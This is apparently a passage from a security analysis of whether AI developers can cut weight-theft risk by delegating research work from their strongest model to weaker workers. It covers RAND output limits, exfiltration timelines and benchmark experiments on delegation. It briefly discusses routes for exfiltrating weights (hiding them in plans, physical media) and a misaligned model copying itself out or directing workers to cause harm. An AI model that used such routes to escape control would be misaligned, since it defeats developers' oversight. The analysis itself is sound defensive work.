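RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes per month is a useful test, although RAND meant it for training and research that needs direct access to the weights. RAND expected internal use of finished models to rely on its sealed devices instead. The limit allows about 12.5 billion tokens per month, or 4,800 per second. Nine copies writing 20,000 tokens per second each would produce about 37 times that.

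If the strongest model sends out only plans of about 700 tokens, the upper end of what Anthropic reported for its adviser, and 10,000 workers each receive ten plans per day, the total is about 8.4 gigabytes per month. With a limit set at that level, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take about five years, compared with ten months at 50 gigabytes per month. RAND warns that if the model is a mixture of experts, a quarter of the weights might be enough for a dangerous model. Stealing that much would take 15 months under the lower limit, compared with two and a half months under the higher one. The developer would probably have several chances to notice during those 15 months.

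A developer could get part of this gain without delegation by running every agent on the strongest model inside the enclave, removing the reasoning and sending out only commands and finished code. But agents issue commands constantly, and each one has to cross the boundary to reach the machines where experiments run. A lead that hands over whole tasks crosses it far less often. The limit also has to leave room for evaluation results, interpretability findings and training records, so in practice it would be higher than 8.4 gigabytes.

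Security experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Delegation mostly addresses the concern about harm, since it reduces the traffic the limits would obstruct. An attacker could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary plans, which would be slow but hard to detect.

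The limit also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insiders, though this version of their draft has no measures specific to them. A lead model that can only send short plans has fewer ways to smuggle out its weights than an agent that issues thousands of commands an hour, but it could still ask a worker to do something harmful.

### Stealing a worker model instead

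A worker model good enough to do most AI research is also valuable, and delegation requires the developer to run many copies of it. A thief who can't reach the strongest model may steal the worker instead, so delegating can leave the developer worse off.

Suppose delegation cuts the strongest model from 25 research copies to 9 and adds 40 copies of a new worker model. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of compromise and no flaw is shared between copies, the chance of losing the strongest model falls from 12% to 4%, but the chance of losing at least one of the two models rises to 22%. Delegation is then an improvement only if the worker model is worth less to a thief than about 40% of the strongest model's value. This break-even point is roughly the number of copies removed divided by the number added, or 16 ÷ 40. If the worker copies are less well guarded and each has a 1% chance of compromise,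 it falls to about 23%.

The value of a stolen worker model depends on how good the thief's own models are. If a rival's best model is six months behind the strongest one, stealing the strongest would save the rival six months. Stealing a worker five months behind the strongest would save one month, or about 17% as much, and delegation would clearly reduce the expected loss. Stealing a worker three months behind would save half as much as stealing the strongest, which is above break-even.

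Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, researchers would use models at least two to three months behind the developer's best. Measured by their lead over a rival six months behind, these models would be worth half to two-thirds as much as the strongest model. The estimate is crude because months of progress are not all equally valuable, and Amodei was discussing older models, not smaller ones.

Each time a developer distils a better worker from its strongest model, the gap between the two also narrows. The better the workers are at research, the more reason the developer has to doubt that using them has made theft less damaging.

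The best reply to this objection is that the developer can use models it already sells as workers. Many copies of these models are running anyway, and the developer has already accepted the risk that they will be stolen. At the rate estimated earlier, serving GPT-5 to customers took about 11,000 copies, so another 40 for research would barely change the risk. The objection therefore applies mainly to workers the developer keeps to itself, such as a model specially trained for AI research.

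The developer could go further and use a model whose weights are already public, which nobody would need to steal. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. But a public model might well do worse research than a distilled one, and the developer would have to worry about whether its makers had hidden something in it, a risk the draft SL5 standard addresses for any outside data.

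Another reply is that a developer could protect the workers at SL4 and the strongest model at SL5. Workers outside the enclaves would still be on a network with no outside connections, in rooms with guarded doors. This works less well for smaller workers, because smaller files are easier to steal. A model that fits on one chip of Nvidia's GB200 rack takes up at most about 186 gigabytes, and an attacker taking out 50 gigabytes per month could copy all of it in under four months. RAND itself warned that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

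#### When the workers are covered models too

A worker model that passes the developer's capability threshold has to go into an enclave along with the strongest model. The enclave would then hold more copies than before, and every command and piece of code the workers wrote for experiments would be subject to its outbound limit. The developer would still get its research done more cheaply, but it would lose nearly all of the security benefit.

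Thiergart and colleagues let each developer choose its own threshold, so a company that wants to run its workers outside the enclaves could set the threshold just above their capabilities. One safeguard would be to fix the threshold before training the workers and have an outside evaluator test them against it. If automating AI research is the capability that makes a model worth protecting, the test should measure how much research the workers can do with a lead to direct them. Testing them alone would understate what a thief gains, because a thief who already has a decent model could use it as the lead.

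Training the workers also creates a route out of the enclave. If the developer trained them inside, it would then have to move the finished weights to the wider network. A 186-gigabyte file is too large for a tight limit on outgoing data, so under the draft standard it would leave on encrypted physical media. An insider could put part of the strongest model's weights on the same drive. If the developer trained the workers outside, it would have to send out the strongest model's answers as training data, and 100 billion tokens would take up about 400 gigabytes. Either way, each new generation of workers needs a large authorised transfer, which several people should inspect. For a finished model, they could check that the file on the drive matches the one that came out of training.

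Keeping the strongest model in a few places also doesn't hide how the developer built it. Plans, code and results from the workers' experiments would be on the wider network. A separate RAND report extends its framework to such algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A thief who copied a month of the workers' results, a small amount of text, might learn which training methods succeed and which fail. A competitor with enough chips could use those results to train its own model.

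## Controlled experiments: which software work weaker models can take over

The enclave can tightly limit outgoing data if the strongest model sends out short plans and weaker models outside write the code. Several groups tested this division of work on software tasks in 2026, mostly to find out whether it saves money. In the most detailed experiment, cheap models helped a strong lead model by gathering information but lowered its score when they wrote its code. In another, a cheap model that wrote code while a strong one managed it did as well as the strong model alone.

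### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment at the AI company Cohere on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access and may not take the original apart. Besides reading the documentation, it can only run the program with different inputs and observe the output. Hidden tests determine the score. The original programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

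The teams used the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. A lead agent received the task and could start up to five workers. Each worker saw only its own assignment and reported back when it finished. Samway and colleagues divided the job into planning, implementation and verification, and told the lead to delegate one of these stages or all three. Workers on the planning stage only ran the original program, noted how it behaved and wrote reports, while the lead made the plan, wrote all the code and tested it.

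The table gives the score out of 100, and the cost and time per task, for teams whose lead kept working while its workers ran. Each figure is an average over three runs of all 200 tasks.

| Team | Score | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Sol lead, Sol scouts | 63.6 | $1.24 | 5.1 |
| Sol lead, Sol coders | 59.3 | $0.84 | 4.2 |
| Sol lead, Sol testers | 59.1 | $1.15 | 5.4 |
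| Sol lead, Sol workers for all three stages | 63.2 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
| Sol lead, Luna scouts | 60.5 | $0.50 | 3.3 |
| Sol lead, Luna coders | 56.3 | $0.45 | 3.5 |
| Sol lead, Luna testers | 58.1 | $0.48 | 4.4 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers for all three stages | 58.1 | $0.72 | 4.5 |

Every all-Sol team beat Sol alone, but cost two to seven times as much and took longer. Delegating only the scouting worked as well as delegating everything, at half the cost. Using Luna instead of Sol for the scouting kept 47.5% of the gain (2.8 of 5.9 points) for 13.9% of the added cost.

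With Luna coders, the team scored 1.4 points lower than Sol alone, cost more and took a minute longer. The loss is small, but it was almost the same when the lead waited for its workers, and repeat runs of these set-ups differed by about a point at most. Luna testers made almost no difference.

To compare the teams, Samway and colleagues defined efficiency as the score a team gains per dollar it adds to the cost of a solo agent:

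efficiency = (team's score − solo score) ÷ (team's cost − solo cost)

They measure the gain over Sol alone in points per extra $100 spent across all 200 tasks. When the lead waited for its Sol scouts, the team scored 63.4 at $1.12 per task, which was 5.7 points more than Sol alone for an extra $148 in total, or 3.8 points per $100. Delegating all three stages to Sol workers gave 1.4 points per $100, and using Sol coders or testers gave at most 2.4.

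Luna scouts gained 51 points per $100 of added spending, while Luna coders came in at −12, meaning that the added spending lowered the score. The scouts' ratio is so high because they added only about two cents per task, and their actual gain was 2.4 points. Luna scouts are nearly free, but a Sol lead with Sol scouts still scored about three points more.

Using a cheaper model as the lead gave worse value. Terra, the middle model, scored 10.3% lower when leading Luna workers than Sol did working alone. A developer that stopped using its strongest model for research altogether could not expect a team of weaker models to match it, at least on this kind of task.

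The results also depend on the model family. On a sample of 30 tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.9 points higher than a solo agent and cost 2.3 times as much. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated anything, and Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored lower than when it worked alone. To benefit from a team, the lead model has to both delegate and make good use of the work it gets back.

### Why scouts help and extra coders don't

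In a second experiment, run once for each team size, Samway and colleagues gave a Sol lead exactly 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Scouts raised the score above that of Sol alone at every size, by 3.2% with two scouts and 7.1% with sixteen. Four coders or testers helped slightly more than two, but the score stopped improving beyond four.

In ProgramBench, models have to copy a program and can learn what it does only by trying it out. Each scout ran the original about seven times regardless of team size, so increasing the number of scouts from two to sixteen raised the total from 15 runs to 109. Their reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters. The lead still wrote nearly all the code, but it had more information about the program.

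Extra coders brought no new knowledge of the program. The lead explored it for about as long as before and then cut the same plan into smaller pieces, so the average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400. Each coder ran the original program only about once. The share of code changes made by Luna, the weaker model, rose from 54% to 85%, but the lead still ran the original only five or six times in its final check, whether it was joining two modules or sixteen. The coders almost never wrote to the same file, so conflicting edits were not the problem.

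The study's headline result is that a team with sixteen Luna scouts came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. That all-Sol team appears to be the one that delegated all three stages, which was the most expensive. The all-Sol team that delegated only scouting scored slightly higher at half the cost. Compared with that team, the team with sixteen Luna scouts would cost roughly 40% less and score about 1.8 points lower, and it would still cost about twice as much as Sol alone.

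In this arrangement, the scouts' reports travel into the enclave, so they don't count against its limit on outgoing data. The lead also doesn't need to exchange messages with its workers while they work. When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other during the work, the scores of all-Sol teams didn't change and those of teams with Luna workers fell. The drawback is that the strongest model writes the code, which has to leave the enclave before anyone can use it. A 2,000-line program takes up roughly 80 kilobytes, as much as almost thirty of the 700-token plans that made a tight limit look feasible.

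### When the task supplies the plan

Samway and colleagues found an exception in Commit0-Lite, where an agent rebuilds 16 Python libraries. For each library, the agent receives the file layout, empty functions to fill in, and the tests that the finished library must pass. Because the structure is already settled, scouts have little to discover, and many coders can fill in separate functions at once. Delegating implementation was the best single choice in eight of ten set-ups, and delegating planning was never clearly best. The evidence is thin, though, because Samway and colleagues ran each set-up only once and Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 tasks.

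In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, independent researcher Liu (2026) reported a stronger result for cheap coders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the manager and GPT-5-mini the worker on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that users reported in Python projects. In each task, an agent has to change the project's code so that its tests pass.

The manager could not open files or run anything. It read the problem report and sent the workers up to three questions, such as where a certain function was and how it handled missing values. The workers searched the code and sent back short written answers. After at most three rounds of questions, the manager had to write a plan, and a worker carried it out. The manager then approved the change or sent corrections, again for at most three rounds.

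| Set-up | Tasks solved | Strong-model tokens per task | Weak-model tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | none |
| Weak worker, strong reviewer | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | none | 15,000 |

The strong manager with a weak worker matched the strong model alone while using 22% as many strong-model tokens. Its lead of four tasks out of 200 does not clearly show that it was better, partly because Liu chose the final prompts by comparing versions on 50 of the same tasks. On the other 150 tasks, the count was 92 solved against 91.

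The management setup needed a capable manager to work. When GPT-5-mini managed another GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, the pair solved 42%, compared with 44% for one GPT-5-mini alone, and used about five times as many tokens. The manager's plans were plausible but named files that didn't exist or missed the cause of the problem, and the worker followed them faithfully.

If the 22% also applied to research work, the hypothetical developer with 25 research copies of its strongest model would need six of them. But Liu estimated the tokens from typical prompts and sessions rather than measuring them, and counted tokens read and written equally, although they use the chips differently. The true ratio could be much higher or lower.

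In early trials the manager could read the code, and it tended to glance at a file and declare that someone had already fixed the problem. It solved at most one of five trial tasks that way. After Liu took away its access to the code and let it ask follow-up questions, it solved three. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but the result fits the security case well, because a manager that only reads and writes short texts is the kind a developer could most easily isolate.

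### Task type, task length or capability gap

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Liu's plans listed the files to change and, where possible, gave the exact text to replace, so the strong model wrote much of the fix. The weak model looked things up for it, made the change and adapted it where the plan was wrong. This resembles a Sol lead with Luna scouts. When Liu dropped the questions and the plan, so that the weak model wrote its own solution and the strong one only reviewed it, the success rate was 53%, barely above the 51% for the weak model alone.

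A fix to an existing project is often short enough to spell out in a plan. A whole program is too long for that, so a lead in ProgramBench can only describe what a module should do and leave hundreds of decisions to the coder. In Commit0, the empty functions and the tests settle most of those decisions. Whether a weaker model can take over the coding seems to depend mostly on whether a short text can describe what the code must do, which varies by type of task.

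Task length alone explains little about where cheap coding models are useful, since they helped with rebuilding a library, which takes much more code than fixing a bug. Difficulty does seem to matter. With the same prompts, Liu's review-only set-up solved 63% of one batch of about fifty tasks and 36% of the next, harder batch. The solve rate of the version with questions and plans fell less, from 64% on the first hundred tasks to about 60% on the second hundred.

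Liu's worker probably also needed less help because it was closer to its lead in ability. GPT-5-mini alone solved 85% as many tasks as Sonnet 4.6, while Luna alone scored only 65% as much as Sol on ProgramBench. But the size of the gap doesn't fully determine the result. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) tested two pairs of models on building web applications, and in both pairs the lead alone scored 20 to 23 points more than the worker alone. GLM 5.2 with MiniMax M3 as its worker scored 8.3 points more than GLM 5.2 alone. GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Luna as its worker scored 5.2 points less than Sol alone, but cost only 37% as much.

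They also tested a much larger gap in ability between the two models, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench. Luna alone passed 9% of these tasks, Sol alone passed 54%, and Sol with Luna as its worker passed 61%. The improvement over Sol alone is three more passes in 46 attempts, so it may be luck, but the weak worker did not visibly hurt the results.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four models as planner and executor (the model that carries out the plan). They compared each mixed pair with a baseline that split the same budget between the two models, each doing both roles. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheap MiniMax M2.7 scored 44 points above the baseline, while reversing their roles scored 8 points below it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below its baseline, so pairing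 a strong planner with a cheaper executor helped in one case and hurt in the other.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the two models must differ enough in skill and that each must suit its role. The role that limited the team also varied by field. A developer therefore can't predict from general capability scores how well its strongest model will lead a given worker, and has to test the pair on its own work.

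### How much steering alone is worth

Some proposals give the strongest model even less to do than Liu's manager did. It would read progress reports and tell a weaker model what to work on next, without working out the solution. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of this kind of steering. It used the same cheap coder, Qwen3.7-Plus, throughout and varied only the model directing it, called the controller. After each round of work, a copy of the coder summarised the state of the task. The controller, which could not see the code, read the summary and either set the next assignment or stopped the work.

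On 80 long coding tasks, with three attempts at each, the coder succeeded 27.5% of the time with no controller. An automatic message that repeated the original goal after each round raised this to 31.25%. With the six controllers, the rate ranged from 24.2% to 36.25%, and GPT-5.5 had the highest. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 33.75%, the same as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model that costs about a twentieth as much.

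The best controller therefore added five points to what a fixed message achieved, but it was expensive. A task directed by GPT-5.5 cost about $35, compared with $2.61 with no controller. The controller's own calls cost about $6, and most of the rest went to the coder, which took 356 steps instead of 136. These figures ignore the discount for cached text, so real bills would be lower.

Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 doing the tasks alone, so their results don't show how much a developer loses by using it only to steer. They do suggest that a strong model adds little when it only assigns the next job and judges progress from summaries. Liu's review-only result is consistent with this. The strongest model seems to be most useful for working out what change to make, which takes more of its time than supervision does.

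A strong lead did not fully make up for a weaker coder either. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the lead only hands out subtasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the lead, the system solved 82 of 100 software tasks when the workers also used Gemini 3 Flash, 76 when they used DeepSeek-V3.2, and 70 when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. A weak lead lowered scores more. On a set of general research questions, replacing the lead with a very small model cut the score from 80% to 57% with the same workers.

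### Which jobs to hand over

These experiments show that weaker models can do much of the investigation that comes before planning, and that the strongest model should often write the difficult code itself. This differs from the usual division of work, in which the strongest model plans and weaker models code.

Arya and Jain give the most detailed breakdown of which software work a weaker model can take over. They had GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3 each build the same five web applications alone. One AI model sorted every step by type of work, and an AI judge graded both models on each type without knowing which model had done the work. The cheaper model matched the stronger one on page layout and styling, where both scored 7.2 out of 10, and did slightly better at setting up the software environment. It scored about two points lower on the logic behind the pages, planning, and checking the finished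 work.

They then gave the lead a list that said which jobs to delegate, which to keep and which to decide case by case. On ten new applications, the lead scored 70.2 alone, 75.6 with a worker but no list, and 78.5 with the list and a cheap worker. This last setup cost 19% less than the lead alone.

In the same experiment, when Arya and Jain gave the lead the list of job types as a plan but no workers, its cost fell by 39% and its score by only 1.3 points. Some of the apparent benefit of delegation may therefore come from a better-organised lead. A developer that wants fewer copies of its strongest model could get that part of the benefit without building a workforce of weaker models.

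The example of a researcher who wants to lower the learning rate earlier in training shows how these findings would apply. Searching old experiments is scouting, which weaker models do well. The code change is a few lines in a known place, so the lead can specify it exactly and a worker can make it. Setting up and restarting the eight runs is mostly environment work. Checking that two runs didn't use the wrong batch size is verification, which weaker models did poorly, so the lead should not leave it to them. Writing a new training system from scratch is closer to the tasks in ProgramBench, so the strongest model would probably have to write most of the code.

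None of these experiments involved AI research, where the hard part may be choosing what to try.

### What the experiments show about copies and time

In Samway and colleagues' study, delegation hardly reduced the strong model's own work on a task. A team of Luna scouts with a Sol lead cost $0.50 per task. The scouts can account for only a few cents of that, because an all-Luna team with scouts cost $0.04 in total. Sol's own calls must therefore have cost about $0.46, a fifth more than when Sol worked alone. When the lead waited for its scouts, Sol's share was about $0.36, almost the same as alone. Even when Luna wrote code, Sol's calls cost slightly more than when it worked alone, because Sol still had to plan the program, join the pieces and test the result.

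Delegation saves many copies of the strongest model for a developer that already runs it in teams, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, but few or none for a developer that gives each task to a single agent. A Sol lead with Sol scouts cost $1.24 per task. Replacing the scouts with Luna would leave a frontier share of about 37% and lower the score by three points.

Other designs reduce the strong model's work even compared with a single agent. In Arya and Jain's web applications, the workers accounted for 8% of the cost, so the lead's own calls cost about $0.62 per application, compared with $0.83 when it worked alone. The saving also depends on how the strong model works. In *Delegent* (2026), delegation cut the cost of a task to 34% of the original for GPT-6.1 Sol but only to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5, which does more of its planning before it works on the code.

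Delegation can also create more work for the strong model, which has to read the code, write the brief, check the result and sometimes repair it. In one small pilot in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a cheap model running on a local machine wrote a correct change that the strong model accepted. But the strong model's part cost $0.186, compared with $0.129 for making the change itself, and the job took 126 seconds instead of 27.

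Delegation made tasks take longer in the experiments that measured time. On ProgramBench, Luna scouts lengthened a task from 2.5 minutes to 3.3 if the lead kept working and to 3.7 if it waited. With Luna workers on all three stages, a task took 4.5 to 6.1 minutes. Sol scouts were slower than Luna scouts, so a developer that already uses strong teams would save time by switching to Luna. Liu reported no times, but a process with several rounds of questions, a plan and several rounds of corrections is unlikely to be faster than a single agent.

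A lead could finish sooner if its workers did large, separate parts of the job at the same time, but in ProgramBench the lead wrote the program alone after the scouts returned, so that part went no faster. The extra minute matters little when the next step is a three-hour training run. It matters more in work made up of hundreds of short edits and tests that must be done one after another. A developer could make up for the delay by running more tasks side by side, but each would need its own lead, and on ProgramBench each lead used about as much of the strongest model as it would have used working alone.

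## How much of the strongest model's work delegation removes

On ProgramBench, a lead model that sent out cheap scout models cost about as much as the strong model working alone, so delegation saved few copies. *Delegent*, which Lingwei Gu and Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo released in November 2026, cut the strong model's cost by two-thirds on long programming tasks without reducing the number of tasks solved. The number of copies may not fall by the same proportion, because a token's price is a poor measure of the chip time used to produce it.

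### How Delegent divides a task

Gu and Lin built their system on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's main conversation plans, edits and tests, and it can start subagents, separate conversations that each handle part of the job. Normally these subagents use the strong model too. *Delegent* adds a relay that sends the main conversation's calls to the strong model and the subagents' calls to a small model on a local chip. Gu and Lin trained neither model for this, so a developer could replace either one.

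The strong model delegates work by writing a brief. In one task, to add module-loading options to a programming language, it asked a subagent to inspect the loader, the cache and the tests without editing anything, and to report in at most 150 words with file paths and line numbers. The subagent searched and read files in a fresh conversation, and the strong model saw only its report, not the files and logs behind it.

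A short instruction tells the strong model to have subagents find the relevant code, reproduce the bug and run the tests, and to make the code changes itself. It explains that the model rereads everything so far at each step, and so saves most by taking few steps itself. The instruction also tells the model to stop keeping a task list and to check any reported fact that its fix depends on. This division of work is close to the one in which cheap scouts helped on ProgramBench.

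For search questions, the small model looks through a collection of documents and returns an answer with quotations, sources and a confidence level. A program then checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document.

### What it saved

The strong model was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the main worker was Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters that fits on one workstation chip. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use problems from real software projects, and DeepSWE has longer, harder tasks.

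| Tasks | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with the worker | Sol's cost per task | Sol's calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 | 46 | $0.244 → $0.108 (44%) | 32 → 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63 | $0.617 → $0.227 (37%) | 61 → 20 |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29 | $2.110 → $0.704 (33%) | 176 → 47 |
| Search questions (694) | 663 | 663 | $0.091 → $0.037 (41%) | 8 → 4 |

Paying commercial rates for the worker adds about ten cents to a DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost.

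A much weaker worker, MiniCPM5, did as well as Qwen3.8 on the coding tasks. MiniCPM5 has 2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, and it helped Sol solve 30 DeepSWE tasks at 34% of the cost. On its own it solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks, while Qwen3.8 solved five of the same 30. The main difference was that the weaker worker made more calls, 106 per task instead of 82. A thief would therefore gain little by stealing the workers instead of the strongest model, because both workers have public weights and neither is much use for hard programming without a strong lead.

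With delegation, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short tasks took about twice as long. Gu and Lin ran the workers on a mixture of shared chips, so a developer with plenty of fast chips for its workers could probably recover some of that time.

Delegation saved a larger share of Sol's cost on longer tasks. On coding tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls alone, its cost fell only to about 60% of what it spent alone, and on 11% of them it rose. On tasks of more than 200 calls, it fell to about a quarter and never rose. The averages for the three coding sets lie almost exactly on a straight line, on which Sol's cost with the Qwen worker is about three cents plus 32% of its cost alone. The three cents would cover work that every task needs, such as reading the problem and writing a brief. Three averages can't establish a rule, and the longest tasks saved more than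 the line predicts, but a fixed cost like this would explain why delegating a short task saves little.

On search, delegation saved more when Sol would otherwise have had to read more. Sol's cost fell only to 63% when a command could pull out just the matching lines, but to between 25% and 31% when the search engine returned whole documents.

Much of the saving exists because Sol was already delegating to copies of itself. Without the small workers, it started subagents on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, and those copies accounted for 53% of its cost. Moving their work to a small model explains 80% of the saving. The rest came from the main conversation, which shrank from 84 turns to about 47, mainly because Sol ran the tests once or twice instead of eight times and stopped maintaining a task list. The cost of the main conversation alone fell from about $0.99 to $0.70, a 29% reduction, which is much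 closer to the ProgramBench result.

### The instruction and the five extra tasks

Gu and Lin ran the 50 DeepSWE tasks with and without the instruction, and with and without cheap workers, to separate their effects. Sol's cost includes any subagents that ran on Sol.

| Workers | Instruction | Tasks solved | Sol's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | no | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | no | 28 | 55% |
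| MiniCPM5 (2 billion) | no | 22 | 51% |
| Sol | yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 | yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5 | yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone cut the cost to 60% of its original level, and adding cheap workers cut it to 33%. Gu and Lin therefore credit the instruction with about three-fifths of the saving. That share depends on the order of the changes, since cheap workers alone cut the cost to 55%. The instruction matters most for the weakest worker, which lost seven tasks without it.

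The fourth row is relevant to a developer concerned about theft because it shows that telling the strongest model to work more economically cuts its cost by 40%, with no new workforce and no extra weights to guard. Against that better baseline, cheap workers lower the cost from 60% of the original to 33%, a 45% reduction.

Qwen workers may also lower the quality of the work. The team with Qwen workers solved 29 of 50 tasks and the team with Sol workers solved 34, a difference of ten percentage points. If each team had faced its own random sample of tasks, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way. Both teams faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to rule out chance. The strongest evidence of a real difference would be if the teams' results differed on only five tasks, and even then all five would favor the same team by chance one time in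 sixteen. Detecting a true ten-point gap four times out of five would take about 360 separate tasks for each team.

The result is therefore consistent with weaker workers doing as well as strong ones, and also with them failing a quarter of the tasks that strong workers would solve, but a much larger loss is unlikely. It doesn't show that the instruction improves on Sol's usual way of working, because that comparison is also 34 against 29. There is better evidence that delegation does no worse than Sol alone, since 138 of 175 coding tasks and 663 of 694 search questions were solved either way.

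Even if the five tasks reflect a real loss, cheap workers still reduce the strongest model's work. Sol's cost per solved task would be about $1.21 with Qwen workers and $1.86 with Sol workers, a saving of 35%. The developer would have to ask whether it could retry the lost tasks or whether only the strong team could ever do them.

### A strong model that plans first

*Delegent* reports a much smaller saving with Claude Opus 5.5 as the strong model. On the same 50 DeepSWE tasks, Opus solved 34 alone and 38 with a small worker, and its cost fell to 69% of what it was alone. The four extra tasks are open to the same doubt as Sol's five.

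Sol edits, tests and fixes in a long loop, making its first edit at turn 18 of 84. Opus learns about the code first, makes its first edit at turn 7, and finishes in 18 turns. It had less routine work to hand over, so about 21 turns per task moved to the worker, compared with 94 for Sol. Opus used most of those worker turns before it started editing, and its briefs averaged 130 words, compared with 45 for Sol's.

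Delegation therefore removes less work from a model that already wastes few steps. If developers train future models to waste fewer steps, delegating to weaker models could remove less of the strongest model's work, although developers would also need fewer copies of that model even without delegation.

### When delegation adds work

Handing over a task creates work of its own. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an independent researcher's account of running small open models as coding workers, sets out the full cost:

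cost of delegating = context + specification + review + recovery + worker

The first four terms are the costs of the strong model's reading, briefing, checking and repairing, and the last is the cost of running the small model. Delegation saves money if the sum is less than the cost of the strong model doing the task itself.

The worker term drops out when counting copies of the strongest model, because the worker runs on other chips. The researcher measured only the strong model's terms and warned against treating the worker as free. Omitting the worker would matter for a budget, but it does not affect the number of exposed copies. Delegation saves copies whenever the first four terms add up to less than the strong model's work if it did the task directly.

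Delegation doesn't always reduce the strongest model's work. In the researcher's small pilot described earlier, in which a laptop model wrote code for calculating a fee, delegation cost 44% more than direct work, even though Opus 5.5 accepted the code. The laptop probably explains much of the delay but none of the extra cost.

Larger trials gave the same result. On five programming tasks with three attempts each, Opus alone succeeded every time, at $0.136 per success. In the two set-ups where a worker wrote the code, one succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, with Opus costing $0.214 per success, and the other in 14 of 15, with Opus costing $0.199. On a second set of 15 small projects, Opus alone succeeded in all 45 sessions, at $0.153 each. With Nvidia's open model Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, 12 of 45 sessions succeeded, and Opus cost $0.350 per session, or $1.31 per success.

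Part of that last failure was avoidable. An automatic check rejected any code that changed the name of a function's parameter, even by dropping an underscore. When the researcher later ran 36 pieces of code that the check had rejected only for underscores, 19 passed the hidden tests. But the strong model had already spent time on a brief for each one.

Delegent more than halved Sol's cost on tasks that cost only $0.24 when Sol worked alone, so short tasks can't be the only reason its result differs from that of *Beyond Benchmarks*. The two also divided the work differently. In *Beyond Benchmarks* the worker wrote the code, so Opus had to understand the job well enough to specify it and then check every line. Delegent's workers returned facts, which take less work to check.

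### From cost shares to copies

The developer in the earlier example needs 25 loaded copies for its research before delegation. If its chip time fell in proportion to these costs, it would need the following.

| Experiment | Strong model's cost after the change | Research copies |
|---|---|---|
| Opus with a worker writing fee code | 144% | 36 |
| Opus with small workers on DeepSWE | 69% | 18 |
| Sol with the instruction only, on DeepSWE | 60% | 15 |
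| Sol with a small worker on search | 41% | 11 |
| Sol with a small worker on SWE-bench Pro | 37% | 10 |
| Sol with a small worker on DeepSWE | 33% | 9 |

In that example, the model's other uses, such as training and evaluation, took 12 more copies. Using Opus as the lead would cut the total by about a fifth, from 37 to 30, but only if the developer did not use the freed copies to run more leads.

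The number of copies needed before any delegation depends heavily on the model's size. vLLM (2026), from an open-source project that makes software for serving models, gives results on recorded agent sessions with each conversation running at 50 tokens per second or more. A 12-chip installation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, served 256 sessions, while a 16-chip installation of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, served only 48. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 40 installations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or 209 of Kimi K3, each with at least one copy of the weights. If delegation cut the strongest model's work to a third, it would remove around 140 of the Kimi K3 installations.

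### Why price, tokens and chip time differ

The proportional conversion probably overstates how much of the strongest model's work delegation removes. Gu and Lin calculated Sol's cost from its price list: $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for input already in the provider's cache, and $10 for output. Each type of token has its own price, but a chip's time depends on how the types interact.

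In the agent sessions behind vLLM's results, the median call had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and more than 96% of the input came from the cache. The table applies Sol's prices to a call of that size, with 96% of the input cached. The last column comes from *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which ran Claude Code agents on two open models with about 30 billion parameters and measured the chip time.

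| Part of the call | Tokens | Share of price | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 136,300 | 46% | included in output |
| New input | 5,700 | 39% | 1–9% |
| Output | 444 | 15% | 91–99% |

Output is 0.3% of the tokens and 15% of the price, yet it takes more than nine-tenths of the chip time. The two sources cover different models, and the call in the table has more new input per output token than Yuan and colleagues saw, so input would probably take somewhat more chip time than the last column suggests. Output's share of chip time would still be much larger than its share of tokens or price.

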